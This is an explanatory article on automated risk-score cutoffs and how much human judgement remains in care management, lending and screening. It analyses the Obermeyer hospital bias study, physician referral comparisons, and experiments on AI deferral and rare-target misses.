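# Automated score cutoffs and the scope of human judgement in medicine, credit and criminal justice

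## What does it mean for a score to settle a case without human review?

An automated score cutoff is a rule that changes how an institution handles a case when the case's computed score passes a set value. Hospitals, insurers, lenders and prison systems use such rules to settle some cases by software and send only the rest to staff. Critics say this reduces the role of human judgement, while defenders say it shifts that judgement to the cases that need it most.

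*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a large American academic hospital where software computes a score for each primary care patient from the previous year's insurance claims and ranks the patients by score. The system automatically puts forward those above the 97th percentile for a care management programme, which gives patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and additional appointment slots. This happens before any doctor has considered whether the programme would suit them.

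Her number is a risk score, which a statistical model or AI system produces to rank cases by a predicted outcome such as future cost, disease, default or rearrest. The 97th percentile is a cutoff (or threshold), the score at which the handling of a case changes. The hospital has another cutoff at the 55th percentile. If a patient scores between the two, the hospital refers her to her primary care physician, supplies some background data and asks the physician to consider whether she would benefit. If she scores below the 55th percentile, the hospital takes no action based on the score.

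The two cutoffs divide the patients into three bands. About 3 of every 100 patients score above the 97th percentile and fall in the automatic band, where the case is settled, or settled by default, without a person reviewing it. About 42 fall between the cutoffs, in the review band, where the hospital asks a person to decide. The remaining 55 or so fall below both cutoffs, in the unprompted band, where nothing happens unless someone raises the case without being asked.

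The definition says "by default" because people can still change the outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the top patients as automatically identified for enrolment, which is not quite the same as enrolled. A patient may decline, or a nurse may notice that the programme makes no sense for her. But she will be enrolled unless somebody intervenes, whereas a patient in the review band is enrolled only if somebody decides to include her.

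Many systems have no unprompted band. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses a design with automatic bands at both ends of the score range. The software assigns the negative class below a lower cutoff and the positive class above an upper cutoff, and sends everything in between to a reviewer. The design is intended for fields such as fraud detection, medical triage and content moderation, where every case needs an answer.

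### Four arrangements under one name

People speak loosely of "automated decisions" or "AI triage" for at least four different arrangements, and an argument about one often fails for another.

In an automatic grant, a person who scores above the cutoff receives something without anyone's approval. The hospital's top band works this way. Marafino (2021) describes another example at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California, where a scheme automatically assigned patients at medium or high predicted risk to follow-up after discharge. The scheme assigned 80,424 patients, nearly one in five of those discharged after it began, so an automatic band can include more than the few people with the highest scores.

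Automatic refusal and clearance happen at the other end of the scale, where a score below the cutoff closes the case. The lender declines the applicant, or the screening software reports a scan as normal. In both cases the software returns a negative and no person reviews it, but the two outcomes feel very different to the people concerned. Their errors also differ, because someone wrongly refused usually knows that she has lost something, while someone wrongly cleared of a disease may not find out for years.

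A cutoff can also trigger a human review. *Using massive health insurance claims data to predict very high-cost claimants* (2019) describes a typical case, in which a model ranks an insurer's members, clinical experts such as nurses evaluate those with the highest scores, and the insurer enrols them only if that seems appropriate. The American provider OSF HealthCare does something similar in its most intensive chronic disease programme, according to *Increasing access to care through digital health for the Medicaid population*. A qualifying score identifies patients, and staff check that they are suitable before enrolling them. In both cases people decide whom to enrol, but the score determines which patients they consider. The insurer in the 2019 scenario has one million members and can treat only 300 to 1,000 of them a year, so the clinical experts evaluate very few.

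In the remaining arrangement, a person decides every case with the score as advice. *Not Home Alone* describes a COVID-19 home-care programme at the Medical University of South Carolina in which a nurse telephoned each patient and entered the symptoms and history into a form. An algorithm then assigned a low, medium or high risk level, which the nurse could override. The levels were separated by cutoffs on a score, but a nurse still handled every case.

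Institutions often mix these arrangements. The hospital in the opening example combines an automatic grant with a required review, and a lender may approve applications with high scores, refuse those with low scores and review the rest. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which arrangement an institution uses. RAND Europe, a research institute now evaluating AI in patient triage for England's DECIDE centre, writes in *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS* that parts of the health service already use the technology, but that little is known about how they use it.

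### Benefit or burden

Whether the automatic outcome helps or harms the person changes the stakes and the law. The clearest recent example of harm comes from the ride-hailing company Uber, which the Dutch data protection authority fined €824,990,000, as the European Data Protection Board reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, according to the authority, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, without meaningful human involvement, and the drivers lost income. The law firm Hunton writes in *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026) that the case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France, and that Uber has appealed and disputes both the findings and the amount.

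An automatic grant, such as a hospital's offer of a nurse to 171 patients, draws few complaints from those who receive it, which makes it easier to defend and also easier to leave unexamined. But if places are scarce, other patients lose out, because a doctor cannot give someone further down the list a place that software has already filled by default.

British law distinguishes between favourable and adverse automated decisions in law enforcement, but not in its general rule. The general rule, introduced by section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, treats an automated decision as significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one, good or bad. For law enforcement, section 50A of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, fully in force since February 2026, counts only adverse effects. When software alone makes a significant decision, the person is normally entitled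 to learn of it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. On the wording of section 50A, then, a person has none of these entitlements when a police system automatically decides in their favour.

### Coverage, influence and attention

"Scope of human judgement" here means what people actually decide, and it has three measures. Coverage is the share of cases that a person looks at before the outcome is fixed. Influence is the share of outcomes that a person changed from what the score alone would have produced. Attention is the time and effort a person gives to each case they review.

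The three can diverge. In an invented example, three loan offices each receive the same 100 applications and use the same score.

| | Cases a person sees | Minutes per case seen | Outcomes a person changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| Office B | 20 | 15 | 6 |
| Office C | 20 | 3 | 1 |

In Office A, a reviewer sees every application, but every outcome is the one the score would have produced, so coverage is full and human influence is zero. Office B lets software settle 80 cases and spends the same five hours as Office A reviewing the other 20. Coverage falls to 20%, but attention per case rises fivefold and influence rises to 6%. Office C also automates 80 cases but uses four of the five hours for something else, so its reviewers are as hurried as those in Office A. Offices B and C have identical cutoffs, so the cutoff alone doesn't determine whether reviewers give each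 case more attention.

Influence is measured against what the score alone would have done, which is not always obvious in a review band. At the hospital, the natural reading is that a patient in the middle band is not enrolled unless her doctor acts, so every enrolment by a doctor counts as influence. More influence is not always better. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes between reviewers who correct a machine error, accept one, needlessly change a correct output, or pass an ambiguous case upwards. Office B's six changes might all be corrections or all be mistakes, and Office A's zero might mean that a careful reviewer agreed with the score 100 times or that nobody was really reading the cases.

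The UK regulator, the ICO, has faced the same ambiguity because the law depends on whether human involvement is "meaningful". Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), requires a trained person with the authority to alter the decision to assess the relevant facts before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. In the terms used here, the draft requires full coverage and the power to influence decisions, but it sets no rate at which reviewers must change them.

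### Two rival answers

One answer is that cutoffs take decisions away from people. A score reflects only the recorded data. A loan officer who speaks to an applicant may learn that her missed payments coincided with a stay in hospital, but if software refuses her first, nobody is likely to find out. Mistakes in an automatic band are also the least likely to be found, because nobody with the power to correct them is looking. On this view, the review band contains only the cases that software has not already decided, and an institution under pressure to save money can always narrow it.

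The other answer is that cutoffs free people to review the cases that need them, an approach known as selective automation. Muric and Minton's simplest version of the argument assumes that the score is an accurate probability and the reviewer never errs. If the software accepts a case with a score of 0.95, it will be wrong one time in twenty, so reviewing that case prevents 0.05 errors on average. Reviewing a case with a score of 0.5 prevents 0.5 errors, ten times as many. Staff who can review only a fixed number of cases should therefore choose those with scores near 0.5, and a rule that makes them review every case wastes most of their time.

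That argument holds only if the score is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability turn out positive. Calibration describes groups of cases, so it doesn't show which cases within a group are exceptions. A score calibrated for one outcome may also be badly off for another.

Both camps can accept the same arithmetic and still disagree. Suppose the software scores 1,000 cases at 0.95 and 40 cases at 0.5. Accepting its decisions without review would produce about 50 errors in the first group and about 20 in the second, so most of the errors are in cases where the software is confident. But finding those 50 errors takes 1,000 reviews, or 20 per error, compared with two per error in the second group. Someone who cares most about coverage will object that nobody checked the 50 cases with errors, while someone who cares most about reviewers' attention will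 consider 1,000 reviews a bad use of their time. Once we relax the example's assumptions, the disagreement becomes factual. It then depends on whether the high scores are as reliable as they appear, whether reviewers catch the errors put in front of them, and whether the time saved goes to the review band, as in Office B, or disappears, as in Office C.

Researchers can test some of this with a regression discontinuity, a study design that compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. The two groups are nearly alike except in how the institution handles them. If patients at the 96.9th and 97.1st percentiles are about equally ill but join the programme at very different rates, the automatic step is the likely reason.

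### Judgement about the rule

When a score settles a case automatically, people have already decided what it should predict and where the cutoff should lie, so they exercise some of their judgement in setting the rule instead of deciding each case. At the hospital, the score predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its developers used as a proxy for the patient's need. That choice affected far more patients than a doctor's decision about a single case. The choice of cutoff also affects many patients at once. In a hospital with 50,000 patients, lowering the automatic cutoff from the 97th to the 95th percentile would remove the doctor's decision for about 1,000 more patients.

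Some proposals make this judgement explicit and give it to a named person. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) sets out a procedure in which a fraud-operations manager weighs each candidate policy against limits on risk and reviewers' workload, then decides which score ranges the software may approve or block and which stay with reviewers. Lonkar likewise treats tolerance thresholds as decisions about risk and wants people to set them before anyone sees the test results, presumably so that nobody can adjust them to suit the system.

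The ICO's draft counts judgement of this kind as human involvement in some cases but not in others. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards it accepts and its till rejects the rest, a human made that decision and the till only applied it. If a lettings platform weighs an applicant's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then turns her away, the system has made a decision about her. The people who designed it do not count as having taken part, because they finished their work before she applied and could not have altered her result. A risk score with a cutoff nearly always resembles the lettings platform, because however much judgement its designers exercised, they did not assess the person being scored.

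## What happened where the highest-scoring patients were put forward for extra care by default?

The American hospital with cutoffs at the 97th and 55th percentiles became well known because Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in its risk score. Their article also has a short section, "Relation to human judgment", on what the hospital's doctors did with the score. The section is directly relevant to how much the doctors decided, because the hospital used both an automatic band and a review band.

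The researchers followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They counted in patient-years (one patient observed for one calendar year) because the hospital rescored its patients for each enrolment period. Of the 100,009 patient-years, about 3,000 fell in the automatic band, 42,000 in the review band and 55,000 in the unprompted band.

### Most of the automatic band stayed outside the programme

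Enrolled patients accounted for only 1.3% of the patient-years in the sample, while about 3% of patient-years were above the automatic cutoff. Even if every enrolled patient had scored above the cutoff, the programme would have taken only 43% of that group and left out at least 1,700 of every 100,000 patient-years in the sample.

It is easy to mistake patients who were identified for the program for patients who were enrolled in it. *Activity*, a university course notebook, tells students that the top 3% were "automatically enrolled" and has them label patients that way from their percentile alone, although the data contain a separate variable for enrolment. The original article's wording makes this mistake easy. Its graphs label the upper cutoff "Defaulted into program", and its abstract refers to patients "receiving additional help" when the figures it gives are for patients the software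 had identified.

Administrative conditions may have kept some of the other 1,700 patients out. Obermeyer and colleagues report that a patient had to attend certain practices, live outside a nursing home and stay continuously insured. They also write that enrolment largely reflected how doctors responded to the score. On their account, doctors received background data and a prompt for every patient at or above the 55th percentile, which, read literally, includes the top 3%. If that is right, the "default" worked more like a strong recommendation, and a doctor could prevent enrolment by doing nothing. Some patients may also have declined. The article does not break down the reasons, but the default was weak, since more than half of the patients it covered were not enrolled.

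The article also doesn't give enrolment by band, which would show how much each route contributed. The researchers must have had these figures, because one of their simulations uses the actual enrolment rate within each percentile of the score. Without them, the available figures show only that doctors enrolled between zero and about 3% of the patients referred to them. The upper limit assumes that all 1,300 enrolled patient-years came from the review band.

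A fair number of the enrolled patients probably came from the review band, judging by their costs. Patients in the top 5% of scores cost about $34,000 a year, some 4.5 times the sample average of roughly $7,600. A simulation of enrolment, which drew patients at random within each percentile at that percentile's actual enrolment rate, produced a group that cost only about 3.4 times the average. One would expect a higher figure if nearly everyone enrolled had come from above the 97th percentile. This is an inference from rounded averages, and a direct count could overturn it.

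Someone could attempt that count using the synthetic data that the researchers released because the patients' records are confidential. It consists of artificial records with the same broad statistical patterns as the originals. Gupta, Broughton and colleagues, in *Learning unbiased risk prediction based algorithms in healthcare* (2025), describe it as covering 48,784 patients and 160 variables, including the risk score and enrolment. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reports 452 enrolled patients in the file, or 0.9%, but doesn't divide them by band. About 1,460 records are above the 97th percentile, so no more than 31% of the automatic band could have been enrolled in this version. A count by band would still need cautious interpretation, because software that reproduces averages and correlations may not accurately reproduce the small group with the highest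 scores.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

The software calculated the score from claims data on age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but excluded race. It used predicted cost as a measure of need.

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, while in the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But cost did not reflect need equally in the two groups. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on barriers to care, such as transport and competing demands from work or children, and on mistrust and unequal treatment by doctors. Patients who get less care for the same illness have lower bills, so a program trained to predict cost ranks them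 lower.

Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At a given score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure also averaged 5.7 mmHg higher, and their glycated haemoglobin, a measure of long-run blood sugar, 0.6 percentage points higher.

The researchers ran a simulation to see how this affected which patients were put forward automatically. They compared the White patient just above the 97th-percentile cutoff with the Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

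That second figure measures the size of the bias, but a better score might not reach it. The swaps used patients' recorded illnesses, which no forecast can fully anticipate, and they ran in one direction only, so a sick White patient below the cutoff never displaced a healthier White patient above it. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the group above the 97th percentile when the model predicted cost, 21.0% when it predicted emergency and hospital costs, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The last model was less accurate on cost, as its top group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's.

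Later work on the synthetic data suggests that cost scores were distorted by sex as well as race. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) reports that a model trained on cost overstated women's chronic conditions relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, a gap that did not appear in a model trained on health. This finding comes from artificial records and may not hold for the original patients. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) concludes from the same data that when developers have only a proxy such as cost to train on, leaving out some predictors can make a tool both more accurate and fairer.

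Enrolment may also raise a patient's later score. Using synthetic data, *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* sorted patients into high and low need twice, once by their chronic conditions and once by their costs. Sorting by cost missed 38% of the high-need patients overall but only 13% of those in the programme. It also wrongly marked 64% of the programme's lower-need patients as high-need, against 37% overall. One explanation is that closer supervision leads to more treatment and larger bills, which would raise later scores and tend to make an automatic cutoff put the same people forward again. But the hospital did not choose patients at random, so those who joined may have differed from the start.

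### Did the doctors correct the score?

A doctor can see that a patient is sicker than her bills suggest. If doctors at the hospital acted on such knowledge, enrolment should have differed from what the score alone would have produced. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by comparing actual enrolment with enrolment under four simulated rules that each filled the same number of places.

| Who gets the places | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
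|---|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Random patients within each score percentile | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Patients with the most predicted conditions within each percentile | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Patients with the highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Patients with the most predicted conditions | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The benchmark for human influence is a random draw that keeps the number enrolled at each percentile the same but selects patients within each percentile at random, regardless of race or anything else about them. The Black share of actual enrolment was 0.9 percentage points higher than this benchmark, a difference of about 12 of the 1,300 enrolled patient-years.

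The researchers conclude that doctors "redress a small part of the algorithm's bias", though far less than a model trained on a different outcome would. Their own test does not support the claim that doctors redress any of it. The P value is 0.8348, meaning that if enrolment had ignored race within each percentile, chance would still produce a gap of at least this size more than four times in five. The gap is even smaller in the table that describes the sample, which puts the Black share of the programme at 18.2%, almost exactly the benchmark, rather than the 19.2% used in the comparison. The article does not explain the difference.

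The article's standard errors are hard to reconcile with its P value. It gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points for both the actual and the simulated share. If the two estimates were independent, the 0.9-point gap between them would be about two standard errors, with a P value near 0.03. But 0.3 looks too small for a group of this size, since simple sampling error on a 19% share of 1,300 observations is about 1.1 points. The reported P value implies an even larger standard error for the gap, more than 4 points. If that is right, the data rule out neither a moderate correction by doctors nor a moderate worsening.

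The second half of the claim is better supported. Had doctors picked the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score, 26.9% of those enrolled would have been Black, nearly 8 points more than the actual share. That difference is far outside simple sampling error, although the very wide margin implied by the P value would weaken this comparison too. By choosing differently among patients with the same score, doctors could have achieved most of the increase to 29.2%, the share the health model reached when it could choose from everyone.

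Measured by illness, too, enrolment looks like a random draw. Enrolled patients accounted for 3.3% of all chronic conditions, against 3.4% for random patients with the same scores and 6.4% for the sickest. But enrolled patients cost about a third less than random patients with the same scores, so something besides the score must explain the difference. Doctors may have passed over people whose bills came from a single expensive episode. The exclusion of nursing-home residents could have had a similar effect, as could any savings the programme made during the year. The figures do not separate doctors' decisions from eligibility rules, so even a clear racial difference would not have proved that doctors caused it.

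Changing what the software predicted had a more visible effect. Its manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Training the model on an index that combined health and cost, as the researchers suggested, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The national and hospital results use different measures and cannot be compared exactly, but the change removed most of the disparity nationally, whereas three years of individual decisions at the hospital had no detectable effect on it.

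The study does not show that the cutoff weakened the doctors' judgement, because it has no comparison programme without one. If there had been no cutoff, these doctors might have enrolled more of the sick Black patients whom the score ranked too low, or fewer. The article also has no data on how long doctors spent on a referral, whether they opened the background information, or how often they proposed someone from below the 55th percentile. A regression discontinuity analysis at the 97th percentile would need the enrolment rates on either side, which the researchers calculated but did not report.

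### Whom doctors find without a score

A German study partly fills a gap in the hospital evidence, because its doctors chose patients before seeing any score. Freund, Gondan and colleagues (2013), in *Comparison of physician referral and insurance claims data-based risk prediction*, asked 14 doctors at 10 primary care practices to review a list of all their patients insured with one large health fund. The doctors could name up to 30 patients for a planned programme to prevent avoidable hospital stays. Commercial software used claims from 2007 and 2008 to estimate each person's chance of a hospital admission in 2010, and selected those above the 90th percentile. Both methods included only patients with certain chronic illnesses, such as diabetes or heart failure. The doctors made their choices in the autumn of 2009, and the programme did not start until the end of 2010, so the researchers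 could observe what happened to all the patients without it.

| Chosen by | Patients | Median age | Admitted 2007 | Admitted 2008 | Admitted 2009 | Admitted 2010 | Died in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors only | 203 | 70 | 16% | 22% | 27% | 26% | 2% |
| Software only | 281 | 78 | 70% | 66% | 47% | 49% | 10% |
| Both | 30 | 75 | 60% | 53% | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| Neither | 5,351 | 56 | 17% | 16% | 18% | 19% | 2% |

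Doctors and the software chose largely different patients. Only 30 of the 514 patients selected were on both lists. Two random lists of the same sizes, drawn from the whole population, would share about 12 names, and more if drawn only from people with a qualifying illness, so the overlap was little more than chance would produce.

The software predicted hospital admissions better than the doctors did. The patients it selected had 80% more admissions in 2010 than those the doctors selected. But many of the software's patients were very old and very ill, and one in ten died within the year. A programme that teaches people to manage a chronic illness may come too late for some of them.

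Freund and colleagues suggest that doctors may be able to predict decline in people who are still fairly well, because admissions among the doctors' patients rose by 34% a year between 2007 and 2010, while those among the software's patients fell by 15% a year. The yearly figures support this less than the overall trend does. The share of the doctors' patients who went into hospital rose from 16% to 27% by 2009, the year the patients were chosen, and then stayed level. The doctors may just have noticed who had been getting worse. The fall among the software's patients can be explained by regression to the mean. The software selected people who had had two unusually bad years, and such people tend to have more ordinary years afterwards. Most of the fall had already happened by 2009.

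Even so, a patient whose risk is rising from 16% to 27% is a plausible candidate for preventive care, and a claims model that gives more weight to past admissions will often miss her. Of the roughly 1,200 people who went into hospital in 2010, 83% were on neither list.

*Comparison of Provider and Plan Based Targeting Strategies for Disease Management* found a similar split in the United States between the patients chosen by medical practices and those chosen by a health plan using claims. The practices targeted 38% of patients and the plan 16%, but only 7% met both sets of criteria. The practices persuaded half of their targeted patients to take part, and the plan persuaded 13%. Patients may respond better to an invitation from a doctor they know, so the higher uptake alone does not show that the practices chose more suitable people.

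But doctors do appear to weigh suitability. *Clinician Considerations When Selecting High Risk Patients for Care Management* reports 20 interviews at a large health system where clinicians chose patients from lists drawn up by an algorithm. They considered traits that clinical data systems seldom record, including some that would make it easier for a patient to take part. The earlier research that Freund and colleagues cite also found that German doctors favoured patients who seemed willing and able to take part.

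This suggests a more favourable reading of the American hospital's figures. Doctors who enrolled patients no sicker than those picked at random may have been looking for people who would benefit, which the number of chronic conditions measures poorly. But willingness can be as misleading a sign as cost. A patient who misses appointments because she cannot leave work may look uninterested, and the barriers that reduced spending on Black patients could also make doctors think them less willing. *Implementing a Hybrid Approach to Select Patients for Care Management* (2016), which examined how clinicians picked patients from computer-made lists, recommends training and monitoring to guard against such unintentional bias.

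### Reserving places for each route

If doctors and software find different patients, an institution can decide in advance what share of places each should fill. UW Health, a large health system in Wisconsin, did this for a programme that gave Medicare patients a nurse to coordinate their care. When the programme began in 2018, it decided to identify 80% of patients through monthly scores and 20% through referrals from primary care doctors (Smith, Yu and colleagues, 2022, *Impactability Modeling for Reducing Medicare Accountable Care Organization Payments and Hospital Events*).

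The American hospital had fixed the score at which a patient's handling changed, but not the share of patients who would come in by each route. The Wisconsin health system set the shares, reserving a fifth of places for patients referred by doctors. High scorers therefore cannot take every place before a doctor has named anyone, and a doctor can refer a patient whose score would never have prompted a review. If the health system holds to the plan, the reserved fifth also limits referrals. Once those places are filled, another patient can get in only if her score qualifies her, however good her doctor's reasons.

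Wisconsin also changed what the software predicted. A risk score estimated the chance of a hospital admission or death within six months, and a "benefit score" estimated how much a patient's Medicare payments would fall if she joined. Important inputs included missed appointments and use of the online patient portal. Both help indicate whether a patient is likely to engage, which the German doctors seemed to be judging for themselves, among other things.

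The results were mixed. In an older, more intensive Wisconsin programme, whose staff had developed the benefit score, high-benefit patients had fewer hospital visits than similar patients outside it, and Medicare payments for them averaged $1.15 million less per 100 patients over a year. In the new programme, high-benefit patients at high risk also had fewer hospital visits, but those at moderate risk did no better than their matched counterparts. The score's predictions of benefit therefore did not hold for the healthier patients added by the expansion. Smith and colleagues grouped patients by risk and predicted benefit, not by how they were selected, so it is unclear whether the fifth whom doctors were to name gained more from the programme than the four fifths whom the scores were to find.

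## How can a cutoff narrow what people consider, even in the cases still sent to them?

A cutoff removes some cases from human review, which lowers coverage. It may also change how people handle the cases they still receive, and coverage does not measure that change.

A cutoff could narrow what people consider in five ways. Automatic decisions may use up places that reviewers would otherwise have given out. Reviewers may infer something about a case from the fact that it was sent to them. Cases that need action may become rare among those sent for review. Staff may lose practice and feedback once they stop seeing clear cases. And people may stop thinking about cases that nobody prompts them to consider.

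The evidence for these effects is uneven. The loss of places follows from arithmetic. Experiments have measured how people respond when a machine defers a case to them and when targets are rare, but few have done so around a real cutoff. Studies of the effects of lost practice conflict, and the claim that people neglect cases they aren't prompted to consider still rests mostly on argument.

### When the automatic band uses up the places

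Suppose a care programme has 100 places. Software fills 80 of them with the highest scorers, and the hospital refers the next 420 patients to their doctors. The doctors have 20 places to give, so they can accept at most 4.8% of the patients they review. The hospital then lowers the automatic cutoff so that software fills 95 places. Fifteen patients whom doctors would have reviewed now get places automatically. The doctors have 5 places left for the other 405, so they can accept at most 1.2% of them.

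Doctors still review 405 of the 500 patients, down only slightly from 420, but they control a quarter as many places as before. They now review 81 patients for each place, up from 21. A busy doctor who expects to refuse 80 patients for each one she accepts has little reason to read closely, so doctors may also pay less attention to each case. Unlike the loss of places, which follows from these numbers, this is a guess about how doctors behave.

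The loss from the lower cutoff depends on whom the doctors would have chosen. If they would have chosen the same 15 patients, the outcome is the same. If their criteria differ from the score's, most of those 15 places would have gone to other people. The German doctors who picked patients without seeing a score agreed with the software little more often than chance, so in a setting like theirs the loss would be large.

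The example also assumes that everyone in the automatic band enrolls. At the American hospital with the 97th-percentile cutoff, more than half did not. If only 40 of the 80 high scorers enrolled, the doctors would have 60 places for their 420 patients and could accept 14.3% of them. Reserving places for doctors' referrals, as the Wisconsin health system planned to do, keeps those places available however many high scorers enroll. The problem is also smaller where the number of places isn't fixed. For example, a radiologist can call back every woman whose scan she finds worrying, however many the software has already flagged.

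### When arrival in the review band carries a message

A reviewer usually knows, or can guess, that software has already scored the case. If patients with high scores go straight into a programme, a doctor who is sent a case can infer that the patient scored below the cutoff. She may take that as a reason to examine the case more closely, or as a sign that the patient can wait.

Researchers who simulate human-machine teams usually assume that reviewers ignore such hints. They collect answers from people working without software, then combine those answers with the machine's. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from nine American states. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

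The clinicians worked from case descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause, alone or together. They judged how likely each of the three conditions was and whether to give the standard treatment for it. Everyone did three cases without software and then six with it. In those six, 125 clinicians saw an AI score for every condition, including some scores the researchers knew to be wrong. The other 134 saw the same scores, except that the message "the model defers to you" replaced any score that was likely to mislead. These clinicians first had to confirm that a deferral was no opinion either way and that they should make their own assessment.

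The results below cover only the conditions on which the AI was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong AI score shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong scores had led clinicians to give more unneeded treatment. Deferral hid those scores, and the rate of unneeded treatment returned to its starting point, but missed treatments stayed as high as when the wrong scores were shown. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, while the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment can do more harm than overtreatment in respiratory failure, so deferral may have left the more harmful error in place.

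They suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the confirmation they had given. Or the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention. A clinician who sees a high score for pneumonia and a blank for heart failure may think mainly about pneumonia. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred, so they do not seem to have taken the deferral as permission to relax.

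Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used clinical decision support and by 2 points among the 78 who had. Experience with such tools may teach people what a deferral means, but the researchers treated this comparison as exploratory and did not test it statistically. The experienced group was also older and had larger shares of men and physicians. Length of training does not seem to explain the difference, because misses rose by about the same amount among physicians as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

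The experiment has other limits. A clinician with a paper case has no patient to re-examine, no colleague to ask and no consequences to face. The researchers chose the deferrals using the correct diagnoses, which no working system has. The cases without AI always came first, so anything that changed during the survey, such as tiredness, would look like an effect of the software. Both groups missed about the same share of treatments in the later cases, as they would if such a change had affected everyone. Such a change cannot explain why one group gave far more unneeded treatment than the other, and 20 minutes is not long to tire, but repeating the experiment with the order reversed would settle whether the order mattered.

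*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which people judged more accurately when told that an AI had deferred. The 198 online participants saw photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti and decided whether each contained an animal. An AI system had deferred on all 80 photographs, and its best guess was wrong on half of them. The researchers varied only what they told participants. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told that the AI had deferred. Revealing the AI's guess lowered accuracy. On photographs where the guess was wrong, participants who saw it without being told of the deferral were right 41.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

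Bondi and colleagues think participants concentrated more because they took the deferral to mean that the picture was hard, but the researchers did not record how long anyone spent on each picture. They also warn that the result is unlikely to hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise.

In the photograph task, the software either answered the only question or left it entirely to the person. The clinicians had three questions about each patient and saw answers to some of them. A cutoff that refers a whole patient to a doctor is structured like the photograph task, though the doctors and the stakes are more like those in the clinical experiment. The clinical result becomes more relevant if the referral includes a list of risk factors chosen by the software, because doctors may think anything missing from the list has been ruled out. The experiments show that people respond to being handed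 a case, but they don't establish how a given hospital's doctors will respond.

Knowing that a machine has handled a case doesn't necessarily make reviewers passive. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave a second reading of mammograms that either an AI system or a colleague had read first. They were about twice as likely to overturn the software's wrong readings as a colleague's. They may have trusted the software less, or its mistakes may have been easier to spot.

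### When the cases that need action become rare

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 cases need action. Software settles the 40 cases with the highest scores, including 30 of those 50. People review the other 960, of which 20 need action. Reviewers used to see such a case once in every 20 and now see one in every 48. These 20 cases also had lower scores than the ones the software settled, so they may be less obvious.

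People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched images for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of them. They missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets respectively. One explanation, from *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who rarely find anything inspect less of the image before answering that nothing is there.

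Three or four of every 1,000 North American women who attend breast screening have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether such rarity matters in a working clinic. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of the cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

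The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), though chance could explain that difference.

The comparison changes the setting as well as the rarity, because the laboratory readers knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated in the clinic, which would have reduced misses there. But a radiologist who knows that a false alarm won't lead to a biopsy is also freer to flag more cases.

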